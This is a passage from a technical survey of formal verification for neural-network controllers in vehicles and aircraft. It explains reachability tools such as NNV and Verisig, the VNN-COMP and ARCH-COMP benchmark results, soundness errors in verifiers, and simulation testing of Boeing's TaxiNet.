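The most ambitious response replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applies this to an aircraft taxiing on a runway. The generator takes a few numbers that describe the aircraft's state, such as its position, and a few more that account for other variation between images. It produces an image, which goes straight to the control network. Together, the two form a single network with only a few inputs, so the input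 set is again a list of ranges and the same proof methods apply. The analysis proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting states.

That guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to a real camera image with a shadow or a patch of snow that the generator never learned to produce. The proof now assumes that the generator can produce every runway image that matters, rather than that the inequalities describe every runway image. Nobody can prove either assumption, but the new one is easier to test. The taxiing study compared two generators using a recall metric, which measures how well a generator covers real images. The result depends on the photographs collected for the test and doesn't measure coverage of conditions that none of them show.

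## Proofs about a network that steers a vehicle

An open-loop proof alone can't establish that a vehicle is safe, because each command changes the situation in which the next one takes effect. Suppose a network always commands full braking when an obstacle is less than 20 meters away. A car traveling at 30 meters per second that needs 36 meters to stop will still hit the obstacle. The earlier commands that brought the car so close at that speed caused the collision, but none of them broke the braking rule.

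Engineers could look for a better rule, but Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues point out in *Verisig 2.0* that it is generally unclear which property of a network would make the whole vehicle safe. Genin and colleagues found such a property for their two-aircraft game, but only because the game was so simple.

Adding the vehicle's equations of motion to the query rarely works either. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) explain in *Verisig* that network verifiers at the time relied on piecewise-linear constraints, but the equations for most vehicles are not piecewise linear. A second network could approximate those equations, but it is unclear what a proof about the approximation would establish about the vehicle.

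### Alternating between network and vehicle

Tools for closed-loop properties compute reachable sets instead. They start from a set of states, such as every combination of a distance between 97 and 97.5 meters and a speed between 25.2 and 25.5 meters per second, and repeat three steps:

1. Compute the set of commands that the network can give in those states.
2. Apply the equations of motion to the states and commands for one control period, which gives the next set of states.
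3. Check whether that set contains an unsafe state.

If no set contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for as long as the tool kept going.

The second step is the weak point. Each command belongs to the state that produced it, but a tool that stores states and commands as separate sets loses that link and has to allow for every combination, including ones that can't occur.

A one-line system shows the effect. Let x be a vehicle's offset from a centerline, and let the network steer it back only when the offset is positive:

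x_next = x − 0.5 × ReLU(x)

Suppose x starts between −1 and 2. One step halves a positive x and leaves a negative x unchanged, so the exact set after the step is −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range. The ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so the correction lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting it from x gives −2 to 2. The lower end comes from subtracting the correction for x = 2 from x = −1.

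The next step starts from the wider set, so the error grows:

| Step | Exact set | Intervals without the link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 |
| 2 | −1 to 0.5 | −3 to 2 |
| 3 | −1 to 0.25 | −4 to 2 |
| 10 | −1 to 0.002 | −11 to 2 |

If the road's edge is at −1.5, the interval method raises a false alarm at the first step, although the vehicle never gets past −1.

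In this example the error grows by a fixed amount per step, but it can also multiply. If the equations of motion rotate a square set of positions and speeds by 45 degrees in each step, an upright box around the tilted square has twice the square's area. If the tool draws a new box at every step, the area is 1,024 times too large after ten steps. Specialists call this the *wrapping effect*. NNV and Verisig each represent sets in a way that limits both kinds of error.

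### Star sets

NNV, the tool from Vanderbilt University, represents sets of states as *star sets*. A star set contains every point of the form

x = c + V × a

where c is a center point, the columns of the matrix V are directions, and a is a list of variables that determine how far to move in each direction. A list of linear inequalities limits the values of a. Despite the name, the set need not look like a star. Any bounded shape with flat faces and no dents can be written this way, as Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, show.

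A network layer first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. For a star set, this changes only the center and the directions:

W × x + b = (W × c + b) + (W × V) × a

The inequalities on a stay the same. An older method described the same shapes by inequalities on x itself, which made this step expensive.

NNV then applies the ReLU to each entry of x. If an entry can be either positive or negative, NNV splits the star in two by adding an inequality to each half. In the half where the entry is positive, the ReLU changes nothing. In the other half, NNV sets that entry to zero in the center and in every direction. Both halves are still star sets, so the result is exact.

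In the centerline example, the starting star has c = 0, V = 1 and −1 ≤ a ≤ 2. Where a is positive, the ReLU outputs a, so x_next is 0.5 × a and ranges from 0 to 1. Where a is negative, the ReLU outputs 0, so x_next is a and ranges from −1 to 0. Combining the two ranges gives the exact set, −1 to 1. The method keeps track of how the state and command are related because it writes both in terms of the same a.

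With *n* ReLUs, exact analysis can produce up to 2ⁿ stars, though Tran and colleagues report that the number is usually much smaller. The approximate version avoids splitting altogether. It uses the triangle that encloses a ReLU's bent graph, the same linear relaxation that appears in proofs about a network on its own. NNV adds a new variable r for the ReLU's output, along with three inequalities. In the example they are:

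r ≥ 0

r ≥ a

r ≤ 2 × (a + 1)/3

The next state is a − 0.5 × r, which again ranges from −1 to 1, so the approximation loses no precision here. In a larger system, it can cause false alarms.

### NNV on two driving problems

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, applied star sets to emergency braking. They trained a ReLU network in CARLA, a driving simulator, to stop a car before it reached a stationary vehicle. Each step lasts 1/15 of a second, and the equations of motion are short:

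next distance = distance − speed/15

next speed = speed + acceleration/15

The controller outputs a braking force, so the team trained a second network to convert it into an acceleration. That network takes the braking force and the car's speed as inputs, and each force has to stay paired with its corresponding speed. Methods based on intervals or on the older description of flat-faced shapes lost this pairing, and after two steps their sets were too wide to be useful.

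Exact star sets preserved the link between distance and speed, but their number grew from step to step. Tran and colleagues proposed a faster method that analyzes the networks exactly within each step, then encloses all the resulting stars in a single box before the next step. The box discards that link, so some wrapping error returns. In this problem, the error was almost zero for the first 45 steps and small for the last five, and the 50 steps took about an eighth as long as with the exact method.

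The safety property required that the time to a collision always exceed the time the car would need to stop under full braking. NNV proved this for 60 steps, or four seconds, from the distances and speeds given earlier. The team then raised the starting speed until the proof failed. The highest starting speed at which the proof succeeded was 26 meters per second for distances of 90 to 100 meters, but only 4 meters per second for distances of 10 to 20 meters. These speeds are limits on what NNV could prove, so a car starting slightly faster would not necessarily crash.

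Those equations of motion are linear and advance in discrete steps. For nonlinear equations in continuous time, NNV uses CORA, a reachability tool. CORA divides each control period into short intervals, approximates the equations with linear ones in each interval, and adds a bound on the error. It represents the reachable sets as *zonotopes*, which are boxes that a linear map has stretched and tilted. A zonotope is a special case of a star set, so NNV can pass the result directly back to the network.

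In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) used both kinds of model on an adaptive cruise control system, in which a network keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one ahead. The lead car brakes suddenly, and the property requires that for the next five seconds the gap stay at least 10 meters plus the distance traveled in 1.4 seconds. With the linear model, NNV proved the property for lead cars that start at 27 to 30 meters per second and found violations at lower speeds. When the team added a small friction term and switched to continuous time, the system was unsafe at every speed they tried.

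Tran and colleagues called the result surprising and blamed the friction term, because they had trained the network on the linear model. But at 30 meters per second, friction slows a car by only about 0.05 meters per second squared, which shifts its position by roughly half a meter in five seconds. A change this small should matter only if the original proof had a very thin margin, and the switch to continuous time may also have contributed. Either way, a valid proof about one model did not guarantee safety under another that an engineer could easily have chosen.

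### Later versions of NNV

*NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2023) added support for vehicle models that are *hybrid systems*, which switch between sets of equations, for example when a car changes gear. It also added support for three kinds of network: recurrent networks, which have a memory; segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image; and neural ordinary differential equations, whose layers are equations that describe change over time.

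NNV 2.0 also speeds up the search. To decide whether a ReLU needs splitting, NNV has to find the range of the ReLU's input over the whole star, which means solving an optimization problem for each ReLU. Version 2.0 first makes a quick estimate with a zonotope and solves the full problem only where the estimate is inconclusive. Users can also set a share of these problems to skip and accept looser bounds.

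Version 3 is mostly about networks on their own. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) extends star sets to video, to networks that process graphs, and to errors in a network's weights, such as those introduced when engineers compress it to fit a small computer. The paper's feature list shows no new kind of vehicle model since version 2.0. Work on closed-loop tools continues, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest round of a recurring comparison of them.

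NNV3 also has a mode for networks too large to analyze exhaustively. It runs the network on sampled inputs and uses statistics to bound the outputs. The NNV team acknowledges in its entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that this gives only probabilistic guarantees. A result from this mode is therefore not a formal proof.

### Verisig turns the network into equations of motion

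The University of Pennsylvania team instead rewrote the network as a system that follows differential equations, because good tools already existed for such systems.

The method applies to networks built from the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid has a convenient property. Its slope depends only on its own value:

s′ = s × (1 − s)

Now fix an input x and introduce an artificial time t that runs from 0 to 1. Define

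g(t) = s(t × x)

By the chain rule, g changes at the rate

dg/dt = x × g × (1 − g)

For any x, g equals s(0) = 0.5 at t = 0 and s(x), the neuron's output, at t = 1. A tool can therefore evaluate the neuron by starting at 0.5 and following the differential equation for one unit of time. For x = 2, g climbs from 0.5 to about 0.88. If x can be anything between 1 and 2, a reachability tool follows all the possible curves at once and computes a range of 0.73 to 0.88, widened by any over-approximation.

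The same method works for tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Its equation is dg/dt = x × (1 − g²), with g starting at 0.

A network becomes a hybrid system with one mode for each layer and an extra mode to set up the first. In each layer's mode, all the neurons of that layer follow their equations from t = 0 to t = 1. The system then computes the next layer's inputs and resets the neurons to 0.5 and t to 0. None of this takes any time on the vehicle, whose state stays fixed until the last layer has produced a command. The vehicle's state then follows its own equations for one control period.

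Ivanov and colleagues proved that the hybrid system and the network give exactly the same outputs, so all the error comes from the reachability tool and none from the translation. They chose Flow*, which handles nonlinear equations but always over-approximates.

They also asked whether any algorithm could always settle a question about such a network. They proved that one exists for networks with a single hidden layer, under mild conditions, and for deeper networks if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement about the exponential function, is true. These results apply only to the network itself. No algorithm can decide which states are reachable for every nonlinear hybrid system, so a closed-loop tool must sometimes fail to answer.

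The team's first example was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb another. Researchers normally count the task as solved if a controller averages a score of at least 90 over 100 random trials. Verisig can prove the stronger claim that the controller scores at least 90 from every starting position in a range. The team split the range into 13 pieces because the network behaves differently in different places and one large set would have accumulated too much error. Verisig proved the claim for 12 pieces, which cover 95% of the range. In the remaining piece, the team found a starting position from which the controller scores 88.

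The second example was a simulated drone with four rotors. Verisig proved that the drone would stay within 0.32 meters of its planned path and so miss the obstacles. The proof needed 16 pieces to cover a starting area of 10 by 10 centimeters.

### Taylor models

Verisig 2.0, released in 2021, no longer treats neurons as differential equations. It approximates each one directly with a *Taylor model*, a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error, an approach that the Pennsylvania team had already used in 2020. For inputs between −1 and 1, a Taylor model of the sigmoid is

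s(x) = 0.5 + 0.25 × x + e, with e between −0.021 and 0.021

Taylor's theorem guarantees the bound on e. The polynomial keeps the link between input and output, and only the small remainder e is an interval. Suppose the vehicle follows x_next = x − 0.5 × s(x). Substituting the Taylor model gives

x_next = −0.25 + 0.875 × x − 0.5 × e

| Method | Range of x_next |
|---|---|
| Exact | −1.134 to 0.634 |
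| Taylor model | −1.136 to 0.636 |
| Intervals without the link | −1.366 to 0.866 |

This remainder is harmless, but remainders grow as the calculation passes through many layers and steps. Once they dominate, a Taylor model is no better than an interval. Verisig 2.0 slows that growth in two ways.

One technique, *preconditioning*, deals with the wrapping effect. Before approximating a layer's neurons, the tool rotates the coordinates to line the set up with the axes, so that a box fits it closely. It then rotates the result back.

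The other is *shrink wrapping*. When the remainder exceeds both 1% of the set's total range and a tiny absolute threshold, the tool replaces the polynomial and its remainder with a slightly larger set that has no remainder apart from rounding error. This adds some error immediately, but the tool can then track the whole set symbolically. Doing it too often would lose useful links.

The method doesn't cover ReLU networks because its polynomials rely on Taylor's theorem. The theorem requires a smooth function, and the ReLU has a corner at zero.

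In *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe found that combining Taylor models for the vehicle with zonotopes for the network takes care. A plain conversion between the two formats loses some of the links between variables in every control period, and the accumulated error soon makes the result useless.

### How the tools compare

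| | NNV | Verisig and Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation functions | ReLU and similar piecewise-linear functions; sigmoid and tanh only approximately | Sigmoid and tanh |
| Exactness | Exact for piecewise-linear networks with linear, discrete-time vehicle models; otherwise over-approximate | Over-approximate |
| Time horizon in the examples above | 50 steps (cruise control), 60 steps (braking) | Up to 112 steps (Mountain Car) |
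| Vehicle model | Linear or nonlinear equations; hybrid systems since version 2.0 | Nonlinear equations and hybrid systems from the start |

Exactness matters most when a proof fails. NNV's exact mode can then compute every starting state that leads to a violation, which engineers can use to decide where to retrain. In approximate mode, NNV runs 1,000 random simulations to look for a counterexample and returns "unknown" if it finds none. Verisig is also inconclusive when its sets are too wide.

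The activation function largely decides which tool to use. Ivanov and colleagues tried NNV on 13 combinations of network and vehicle, all with sigmoid or tanh networks, and it verified none of them. Verisig 2.0 verified 12. The test favored Verisig, and the team noted that NNV's designers had optimized it for ReLUs. Verisig does not accept ReLU networks, so a trial with them would have favored NNV just as heavily.

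The horizons in the table depend on the problem, so they don't rank the tools. A safety proof for 60 steps does not cover step 61. If the task has an end, as in Mountain Car, the proof can run until the vehicle gets there. Otherwise, it is enough to show that a later set fits inside the starting set, because the same argument then applies repeatedly. In the centerline example, the exact set after one step, −1 to 1, lies inside the starting range of −1 to 2, so x can never leave that range. The looser interval result, −2 to 2, does not fit inside the starting range, so it cannot prove this.

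### What a closed-loop proof assumes

A closed-loop proof replaces the vehicle with equations, and the cruise control result shows how much can depend on them. In the braking study, Tran and colleagues fitted the equations to the CARLA simulator and checked them by comparing simulated runs, but their proof does not include a bound on the remaining difference between the equations and CARLA. The proof therefore applies to a model of a simulator, part of which is the second neural network.

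The simulated car also brakes harder than ordinary road tires allow. Its full-braking time corresponds to a deceleration of 12.5 meters per second squared, about 1.3 times the acceleration of gravity. The safety property uses the same braking time, so it would be too lenient for a real car. Engineers can allow for an imperfect model by adding a bounded error term to the equations. This widens the reachable sets and makes them harder to prove safe, and engineers still have to justify the bounds with measurements.

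The models also include assumptions about timing. Verisig 2.0's standard setup assumes that the controller runs at exact intervals and that each command takes effect immediately. NNV's discrete-time proofs cover the car's state only at the end of each step. At 25 meters per second, the car in the braking study travels about 1.7 meters per step.

Most of these proofs also assume perfect sensors. The braking controller receives the true distance and speed, and the proof begins once the car has detected the obstacle, so it does not cover a missed obstacle. Verisig 2.0 can include a sensor if a formula gives its readings for each state of the vehicle. In a benchmark based on a small racing car, the network reads 21 distances from a laser scanner, and the proof calculates them from the car's position. The proof does not cover reflections or dropouts that the formula omits. No such formula exists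 for cameras, so the runway taxiing study had to substitute an image generator.

Finally, the guarantee holds only if the vehicle starts inside the chosen set, which is often small. In Verisig 2.0's version of the cruise control problem, the lead car's speed varies by only 0.05 meters per second. Engineers can cover a larger region with many small sets, but the number of sets multiplies with each additional variable.

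*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* analyzes a more realistic system. It covers ten closed-loop properties for five of the 45 collision-avoidance networks, including the logic that switches between them, with both aircraft at the same altitude. Star-set methods in two tools proved safety in every scenario despite uncertainty about the aircraft's initial positions. Encounters that begin outside the chosen scenarios, or at different altitudes, need separate proofs.

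## Benchmark results: scale, speed and errors in the tools

The standard test for verification tools is ACAS Xu, a set of prototype collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Other systems in the ACAS X family look up their advice in large numeric tables. Researchers trained networks to imitate those tables because small aircraft have little data storage.

ACAS Xu consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 *parameters*, the numbers learned in training. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.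 The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 2 covers every input in which:

- the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away
- the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster
- the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or slower

The intruder's direction and heading can be anything. For all these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, since the highest score marks the worst-rated advice. Property 1 covers the same inputs and requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500.

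The benchmark now applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries.

### From hours to seconds

Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove property 1 for 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, an average of 2.7 hours each, and did not finish on the other four. Two years later, Tran and colleagues reported that NNV's exact star sets were on average about 19 times as fast as Reluplex on ACAS Xu, though they ran NNV on several processor cores.

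The best tools now answer these queries in seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the French tool PyRAT proved property 1 for every network in under three seconds each, excluding start-up time. NNV proved it for 44 of the 45, usually in under 40 seconds. PyRAT ran on a cloud machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor (GPU), which accounts for part of the gain in speed over Reluplex.

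Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries in 2026 within the limit of 116 seconds per query, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes the top tools. It still shows progress among lower-ranked tools such as NNV, which solved 110 of the queries in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and 177 in 2026. MathWorks also uses the benchmark to teach users of its MATLAB software, in the worked example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

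### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organizers give each tool the same networks and properties on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool solves a query if it finds a proof or a valid counterexample within the time limit. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 queries about 467 networks:

| Tool | Queries solved | Share | ACAS Xu queries solved (of 186) |
|---|---|---|---|
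| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 186 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 186 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 183 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 59% | 177 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 53% | 184 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 92 |

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, calculates linear bounds on a GPU and splits the problem where the bounds are inconclusive. Vibecheck is newer. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it beat tools with years of development behind them.

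Marabou and Verisig did not enter in 2025 or 2026, so they have no recent results on the same machines. Verisig would have been a poor fit, because it analyzes networks together with a vehicle and does not accept ReLUs. Marabou could have competed, and its team supplied one of the benchmarks.

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of queries. Almost a third of the queries concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Without those, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91% and NNV's to 48%. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, searches for counterexamples and then attempts one proof with linear bounds. It solved 46% of the queries, so nearly half of the track needed no advanced method. Some teams, however, made their benchmarks harder by removing queries that a basic method could solve. A tool's share is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do on a new network.

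The ranking also doesn't show which queries each tool can solve. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that the leading verifiers complement each other more than any one dominates. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many queries that the other could not. An engineer with a single network to verify may do better with several tools than with the overall winner alone.

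### Network size and perception

The number of parameters says little about how hard a network is to verify. The number of inputs that can vary, and how far, often matters more:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN solved | NNV solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway taxiing, with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
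| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | none |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 105 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | none |

α,β-CROWN solved every query on VGG16, the largest network in the competition. Some of these queries allow only a single pixel to change, so the result isn't evidence that the tool could handle broad changes to a whole image. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, but α,β-CROWN solved only 62% of the queries on them. Each of those queries allows every pixel value to change by up to 1/255 of its full range, which a person would not notice.

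Perception networks in general use are much larger than most of these. ViT-Base, the smallest model in the original vision transformer research, has about 86 million parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. The largest version of DINOv3, an image model that Meta released in 2025, has nearly 7 billion, about 50 times as many as VGG16. A network on a vehicle would probably be smaller than DINOv3 because it has to run on the vehicle's own computer. However, it would usually receive larger images than the 52-by-52-pixel ones used by the competition's object detector, a cut-down version of YOLOv2.

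Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but they usually give up some accuracy. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The most accurate network classified 85% of the images correctly. For 60% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that this network's answer was correct and would stay the same if each pixel value changed by up to 2/255. It ran out of time on 14%. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, classified 58% correctly, and α,β-CROWN completed the proof for 35%.

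Results were worse for traffic signs, where no tool proved any of the benchmark's 45 robustness properties. α,β-CROWN did find counterexamples to 36 of them. These 36 results show failures of the networks more than of the tool, since a counterexample is a correct and useful answer.

### Closed-loop results

The closed-loop counterpart of VNN-COMP is a category of ARCH-COMP, a "friendly competition" that does not rank the tools. The category began in 2019, and the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists its first report, *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded speedups of up to ten times over the previous year, and NNV was among the tools that improved by that much.

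NNV took part again in 2025, but neither NNV nor Verisig entered in 2026. The four entrants were CORA, CROWN-Reach (an extension of α,β-CROWN), immrax and JuliaReach. They worked on 12 problems, including a docking spacecraft, a four-rotor drone and a pole balanced on a cart. Sasaki and colleagues divide these into 23 cases for CORA, which proved 14, found violations in seven and left two undecided. It settled most cases in under ten seconds. CORA proved the cruise control problem with air drag safe in 3.2 seconds, but from different starting speeds than those at which NNV had found violations.

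These systems are small. The largest controller has 512 hidden neurons, and no vehicle model has more than 12 state variables. Neema's illustrative target for the end of Assured Autonomy was 100 dimensions and four to six learned components. Nothing in the 2026 results comes close to that target, though the comparison is a little unfair because the organizers look for problems that several tools can attempt.

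Some successes also cover less than they appear to. CORA proved the cart-and-pole problem only after the team shrank each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original set of starting states. In the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the over-approximation grew too large to be useful.

Training also had a large effect on verification time. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify a navigation controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one with the same structure that was trained on sets of states instead of single points.

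The main closed-loop evidence for ACAS Xu is *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, a 2023 study by Manzanas Lopez, Johnson, Bak, Tran and Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory. It proved ten same-altitude scenarios safe. An earlier version used NNV and nnenum, both of which work with star sets. The 2023 result is stronger than ten more open-loop proofs would have been because it covers a sequence of decisions and the switching between networks, but it involved only five of the 45 networks.

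In a separate analysis, collision-avoidance networks for small aircraft failed an open-loop robustness test because small changes to the inputs sometimes changed their advice. When the researchers analyzed the closed loop, which includes the motion of the aircraft, they could still prove that no collision would occur.

### Wrong answers

A verifier can make two kinds of error. It can report a false counterexample, which wastes an engineer's time, or it can report a false proof. Only a false proof is a failure of soundness, and it could lead engineers to put an unsafe network on a vehicle.

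VNN-COMP's organizers are much better able to catch false counterexamples than false proofs. They rarely know the right answer in advance, but they can run the network on a claimed counterexample and see whether it violates the property. They can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool gains ten points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

Kaulen and colleagues found in 2025 that running the network on the same counterexample could show a property violation on one machine and none on another, because the machines rounded differently. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

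The choice greatly changed NNV's score on the CIFAR-100 benchmark. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 queries, far more than any other tool, and came first under strict scoring with 1,900 points. But α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the 200, so the two tools disagreed on at least 19. With the tolerance, the organizers counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong, and its score fell to −1,140. NNV's statistical mode, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, may have produced some of these answers. In 2026, NNV reported 93 proofs on the benchmark and received no penalties.

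Results conflicted in a similar way on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with counterexamples deliberately hidden from ordinary searches. In 2025, α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for all 50 queries, while CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT 12. Strict scoring penalized none of these proofs, but scoring with the tolerance added exactly 18 wrong answers to CORA's total and 12 to NeuralSAT's. Either all of the proofs were false, or the counterexamples were so close to the boundary that rounding determined the result.

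A tolerance can cause errors because a property that holds exactly as written may fail once the limits are slightly looser. For 2026, the organizers therefore required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and they calculated the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the organizers do not penalize a tool that reported a proof. Two opposite answers can therefore both score in a borderline case. This is reasonable for a competition, but an engineer certifying an aircraft would still need to know which answer was right.

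The 2026 totals of wrong answers need careful interpretation because they include missing counterexamples as well as both kinds of error. Agate, a new tool, had 955, and its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each. Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV had none.

A tool with no recorded errors may still be unsound. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries, while the next-best tool proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they found counterexamples, and they warned that the remaining images might not expose unsound tools. ACT's extra proofs gave it first place on the benchmark. They may be correct, but nobody has confirmed them.

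Benchmarks with known answers avoid this problem. One of them, SAT ReLU, turns logic puzzles into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. The organizers know in advance which 50 of the 100 puzzles have a solution. Four tools got all 100 right in 2026. However, these networks are artificial, and a tool that passes this test could still have a bug in how it handles other kinds of layer.

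The original ACAS Xu results probably also include at least one false counterexample from Reluplex, most likely caused by rounding. Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on 36 networks and reported counterexamples for 35. The query-by-query results from 2026 show violations in only 34 of those networks, and several tools proved the property for the other two.

All of these checks treat the network as a mathematical object or as one software library runs it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing neural network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the code deployed on a device. It proposes verifying that code directly, including its rounding, and provides 912 test problems written in C. The largest network in these problems has about 170,000 parameters, far fewer than VGG16.

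Certificates like Marabou's would be a more complete remedy for false proofs, so it is unfortunate that Marabou is absent from the competition. The VNN-COMP organizers named certificates as a long-term goal in 2025 and 2026 but do not yet require them.

### Do the properties matter?

Benchmark results are good evidence of the tools' relative speed on problems the research community has agreed to use. Whether a proof would make a fielded vehicle safer depends on whether the properties describe real dangers, so the results are weak evidence of a safety benefit.

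Properties 1 and 2 of ACAS Xu illustrate the gap. They account for 90 of the 186 queries, and both concern an unmanned aircraft flying faster than sound, at 1,145 feet per second or more. The intruder is more than ten miles away and moving at no more than about 41 miles per hour. Few unmanned aircraft will ever be in that situation. Of the 47 violations that tools found in 2026, 39 were of property 2, and the networks' designers had already judged that behavior acceptable.

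VerticalCAS, the ARCH-COMP problem based on the ACAS X family, has a more serious flaw. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and is descending, 25 seconds before they meet horizontally. A near mid-air collision means being within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time. But the property as written requires more than 100 feet of vertical separation at each of the first ten seconds, when the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

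At the fastest starting descent, 28.5 feet per second, no network could satisfy that requirement. The aircraft would lose 57 feet in two seconds, and the strongest upward acceleration that the model allows, a third of gravity, would recover only about 21 feet. An aircraft that starts 133 feet above the intruder would then be about 97 feet above it. By the same calculation, no network could satisfy the requirement for an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second. These two descent rates account for four of the five violations that CORA found in VerticalCAS, so those four can't be used to judge the quality of the networks.

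*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* deliberately calls the statements that these tools check "properties" rather than "specifications". A specification should say what the system needs to do, but many benchmark properties have a different purpose. Some, like the logic puzzles, test the tools themselves. Others use random numbers or small image changes that are easy to write down.

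Collins Aerospace, an Assured Autonomy contractor, supplied a benchmark closer to practice. Its networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, a problem the company chose as a realistic use of neural networks in future avionics. The estimates help crews schedule maintenance and can inform pilots during a flight, but they do not steer the aircraft. Some of the benchmark's properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are in given ranges. Seven tools, including NNV, solved all 62 queries in 2026.

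## Simulation studies, monitors and assurance cases

Boeing gave the program's air teams an experimental taxiing system built around a neural network called *TaxiNet*. The network takes an image from a camera on the aircraft's right wing and estimates *cross-track error* (the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the runway centerline) and *heading error* (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's). A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands.

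*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a version of TaxiNet that takes 360-by-200-pixel color images, or 216,000 numbers per image, and has more than two million parameters. Nobody can specify the full set of runway images that a proof would have to cover, so most of the work on TaxiNet gathered other kinds of evidence.

### Searching for failures in simulation

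In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, the Berkeley toolkit. They described the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language in which the user gives each feature of a scene a range or a probability instead of a fixed value. VerifAI picks values from those ranges and passes them to the X-Plane flight simulator, which draws the camera images and simulates the aircraft. VerifAI then scores how close each run came to violating the requirement and can use the scores to direct later runs toward failures.

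Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline. The team also wanted to start the aircraft off the centerline, so it relaxed the rule for those runs. The aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 meters and then had to stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Six conditions varied:

- the starting offset, up to 8 meters to either side
- the starting point, up to 2,000 meters along the runway
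- the starting heading, up to 30 degrees off
- the time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm
- the clouds, with six types from clear to stormy
- the rain, with none in two-thirds of the runs

Across more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the relaxed requirement in only 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%.

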